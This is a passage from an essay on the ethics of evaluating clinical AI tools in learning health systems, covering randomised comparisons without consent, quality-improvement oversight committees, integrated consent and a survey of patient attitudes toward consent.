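They imagine a health system that is deciding how to screen patients with diabetes for eye disease. It can refer them to a specialist, who uses eye drops that blur their vision for hours, or buy cameras that need no drops. It buys one camera, randomly assigns patients to the camera or the specialist, and compares how many complete the examination. Doctors already use both methods, so a patient could have ended up with either. Asch and colleagues say that randomisation adds no risk when three conditions hold:

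- The health system's leaders could have chosen either option in regular practice.
- The choice does not depend on patients' own preferences.
- Measuring the results adds no significant burden or risk.

They would also drop individual consent in such cases. They argue that the realistic alternative to a trial without consent is to introduce one option for everyone, with neither consent nor a proper evaluation. Asking for consent can also bias the results, because patients who agree to join a trial may be unusually motivated and would get their eyes checked whichever method the hospital used.

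Their test assesses the SUPPORT trial better than the trial's defenders did. Many parents would have strong views about a choice that might trade a baby's eyesight against its survival, so the trial fails the second condition. Judging a project by its risk can therefore lead to the same answer as classifying it as research, and for a clearer reason.

#### The problem of the starting point

The first condition brings back a problem with live pilots. A study of an unproven alert looks safe if the hospital is free to switch the alert on anyway. Asch and colleagues clearly don't intend this, because they say new devices need substantially stronger protection. But they give no rule for deciding when a tool is no longer new.

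A safer approach is to compare the project with care that has good evidence behind it, rather than with whatever the hospital is free to do. By that standard, a hospital that switches on an unproven alert for everyone adds the same kind of risk as one that tests the alert in a trial, and would also need a review.

Someone still has to estimate the risk, and the people who propose a project tend to underestimate it. Asch and colleagues recognise this and want someone outside each project to review it. They would accept approval from the leader or committee that normally approves the policy under test. That is quick, but a manager who has already paid for an AI system is not a very independent judge of it. *A risk screening tool for ethical appraisal of evidence-generating initiatives* at least gives reviewers a common set of questions.

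### How AI researchers use the learning health system

In *Learning health system strategies in the AI era*, Steel, Wardi and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to AI and ask whether research and quality improvement are "two sides of the same coin". They worry that researchers have built and validated many models on selected data, while few hospitals have rigorously tested whether the tools help patients. The obstacles they list include inflexible review boards, cost, privacy and competing priorities.

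One group describes silent testing as part of quality improvement, a way to find bias and drift before a clinical study begins. McCradden and colleagues treat the same kind of test as a stage of research. Both groups want hospitals to do it, and neither thinks it should replace a study of what happens to patients. They disagree about who should review the test, which supports the view that too much depends on whether the work is labelled care or research.

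Steel and colleagues also recommend a group at the University of California San Diego called ACQUIRE, which brings together staff from several fields, including members of the review board. It speeds up research and quality improvement projects that match the health system's priorities. A team developing a new alert could get advice from people who know the rules before finalizing the design. The group may come to favor projects it helps plan, so a reviewer who took no part in the planning should make the final decision on anything risky.

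AI strengthens the case against deciding only once, at the start of a project, whether the work is care or research. A drug stays the same after its trial, but a hospital may recalibrate or retrain a model many times. If staff must decide again with each change whether the work is research, they will spend a lot of time on classification. A reviewer who asks how each change could affect patients will get more useful information, and can approve routine updates in advance.

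### A separate committee for improvement projects

Some authors prefer a middle category between care and research, with its own reviewers. Fiscella, Tobin and colleagues (2015), in *Ethical oversight in quality improvement and quality improvement research*, argue that nobody can reliably separate quality improvement from research on quality improvement. A large insurer testing a reminder for its members wants to avoid false results as much as any researcher does. Asking a team about its intentions doesn't help much, since it may describe its aims in whatever way avoids a review or satisfies a journal.

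They propose a committee that covers both, with a process in two steps:

1. The team submits a summary of about one page, covering matters such as the methods, the risks, the choice of patients and consent.
2. A trained reviewer approves the project or refers it to the full committee, ideally within a few days and in no more than a week.

A second member would audit some of the decisions. The committee would include patients, experts in quality improvement and members of the hospital's clinical ethics committee, who are used to weighing risks and benefits for individual patients.

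The proposal by Fiscella and colleagues would give hospitals' local AI projects some outside scrutiny and let low-risk comparisons start without waiting weeks for a research board. It resembles the third category that Julian Huppert suggested for Streams, though it applies to whole projects rather than to access to records.

The main weakness of a middle category is that it needs a boundary with care and another with research. Fiscella and colleagues say that improvement projects differ enough from other clinical research to deserve their own committee, so somebody must still decide which projects are improvement and which are ordinary clinical research. Rewording an existing alert counts as improvement, but a new alert could be either, and the team would have a reason to prefer the faster committee. A separate improvement committee would also add work for small hospitals, which may not have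 enough trained people to run it.

American law limits what such a committee can do. If the Common Rule or the FDA's rules apply, the project still needs a properly constituted review board. Fiscella and colleagues allow for this by suggesting the new committee could be part of the existing board.

### Notice in place of consent

Faden, Beauchamp and Kass went further in 2014. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Informed Consent, Comparative Effectiveness, and Learning Health Care* (2014) summarises their article as proposing that a shorter consent process could replace written forms for many studies, and that some trials would need no consent at all. Both changes would apply only in a learning health system with "ethically robust oversight policies". Few health services are learning health systems in the full sense, so a hospital can't adopt the consent rules without the oversight.

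Under the 2013 framework, the health system would tell patients that it constantly studies its care, both when they enrolled and through waiting-room notices, newsletters and websites. It would list current projects and explain what earlier ones had changed. It would still ask for consent whenever a project might worsen a patient's care or add to their burdens.

Asch and colleagues also want patients to be told by default, but they allow exceptions. Suppose a health system randomly sends patients either a standard reminder about bowel cancer screening or one adapted to their culture. Patients who know about the comparison may respond differently. The health system could withhold the details if it would not normally announce either reminder, but someone else would have to approve this.

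That exception suits a reminder better than an alert. Patients rarely know whether an alert has fired, so telling them about it is unlikely to affect the result, and a hospital testing one would have little excuse for not telling them.

Many patients will not read general notices, and those who do will learn little about any one project because the notices cover everything. A patient who read on a hospital's website that the hospital is constantly learning would not know that an unproven model influences how often nurses check on them. A notice also gives patients no choice unless it comes with a way to object.

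Scott Kim and Franklin Miller proposed a middle option called *integrated consent*. During an ordinary consultation, the doctor explains the treatments, says that the choice between them would be random and asks whether the patient agrees. The doctor then records the answer in the patient's notes, with no separate form. Miller, a leading defender of the line between care and research, accepted in slides for the NIH that detailed written consent can impede useful trials and bias their results.

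Integrated consent would suit a trial of an AI scribe, because the doctor already has to mention the scribe to the patient, but not a trial of an alert that covers a whole ward. Integrated consent also relies on a busy doctor to explain randomisation fairly.

### What would patients accept?

Mildred Cho and colleagues surveyed 1,095 American adults online in August 2014 about some of these options, using three hypothetical studies of standard medical practices. The studies involved reviewing medical records or randomly choosing between usual treatments.

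| What the survey asked about | Share of respondents, depending on the study |
|---|---|
| Wanted researchers to ask their permission | 75% to 80% |
| Would accept spoken permission or a general notice if written permission made the study too difficult | 70% to 83% |
| Thought that the study added risk | 64% to 82% |

Of the respondents, 97% agreed that health systems should evaluate standard treatments. The sample was not fully representative of the country, and people may answer differently when they are ill and the study is real.

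The results don't fully support either side. Most people wanted researchers to ask their permission, even for a study that used only their records, which does not fit well with a duty to contribute. Most also thought that joining a study of standard treatments was riskier than simply receiving them, although Asch and colleagues would say that it often isn't. But a large majority would give up written consent if it hindered the study, so they were not defending the traditional rules either.

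The wording of the question explains part of this. People usually say yes when asked whether they want a say, because nothing in the question suggests a drawback. Far more accepted a simpler process when told that requiring written permission could prevent the research. Asch and colleagues would instead ask people to choose between a trial without consent and a rollout without consent from which nobody learns anything. That question is fair for two wordings of an established reminder, but for a new AI alert it leaves out the option of keeping the alert off until the hospital has told patients about it and someone independent has checked the plan.
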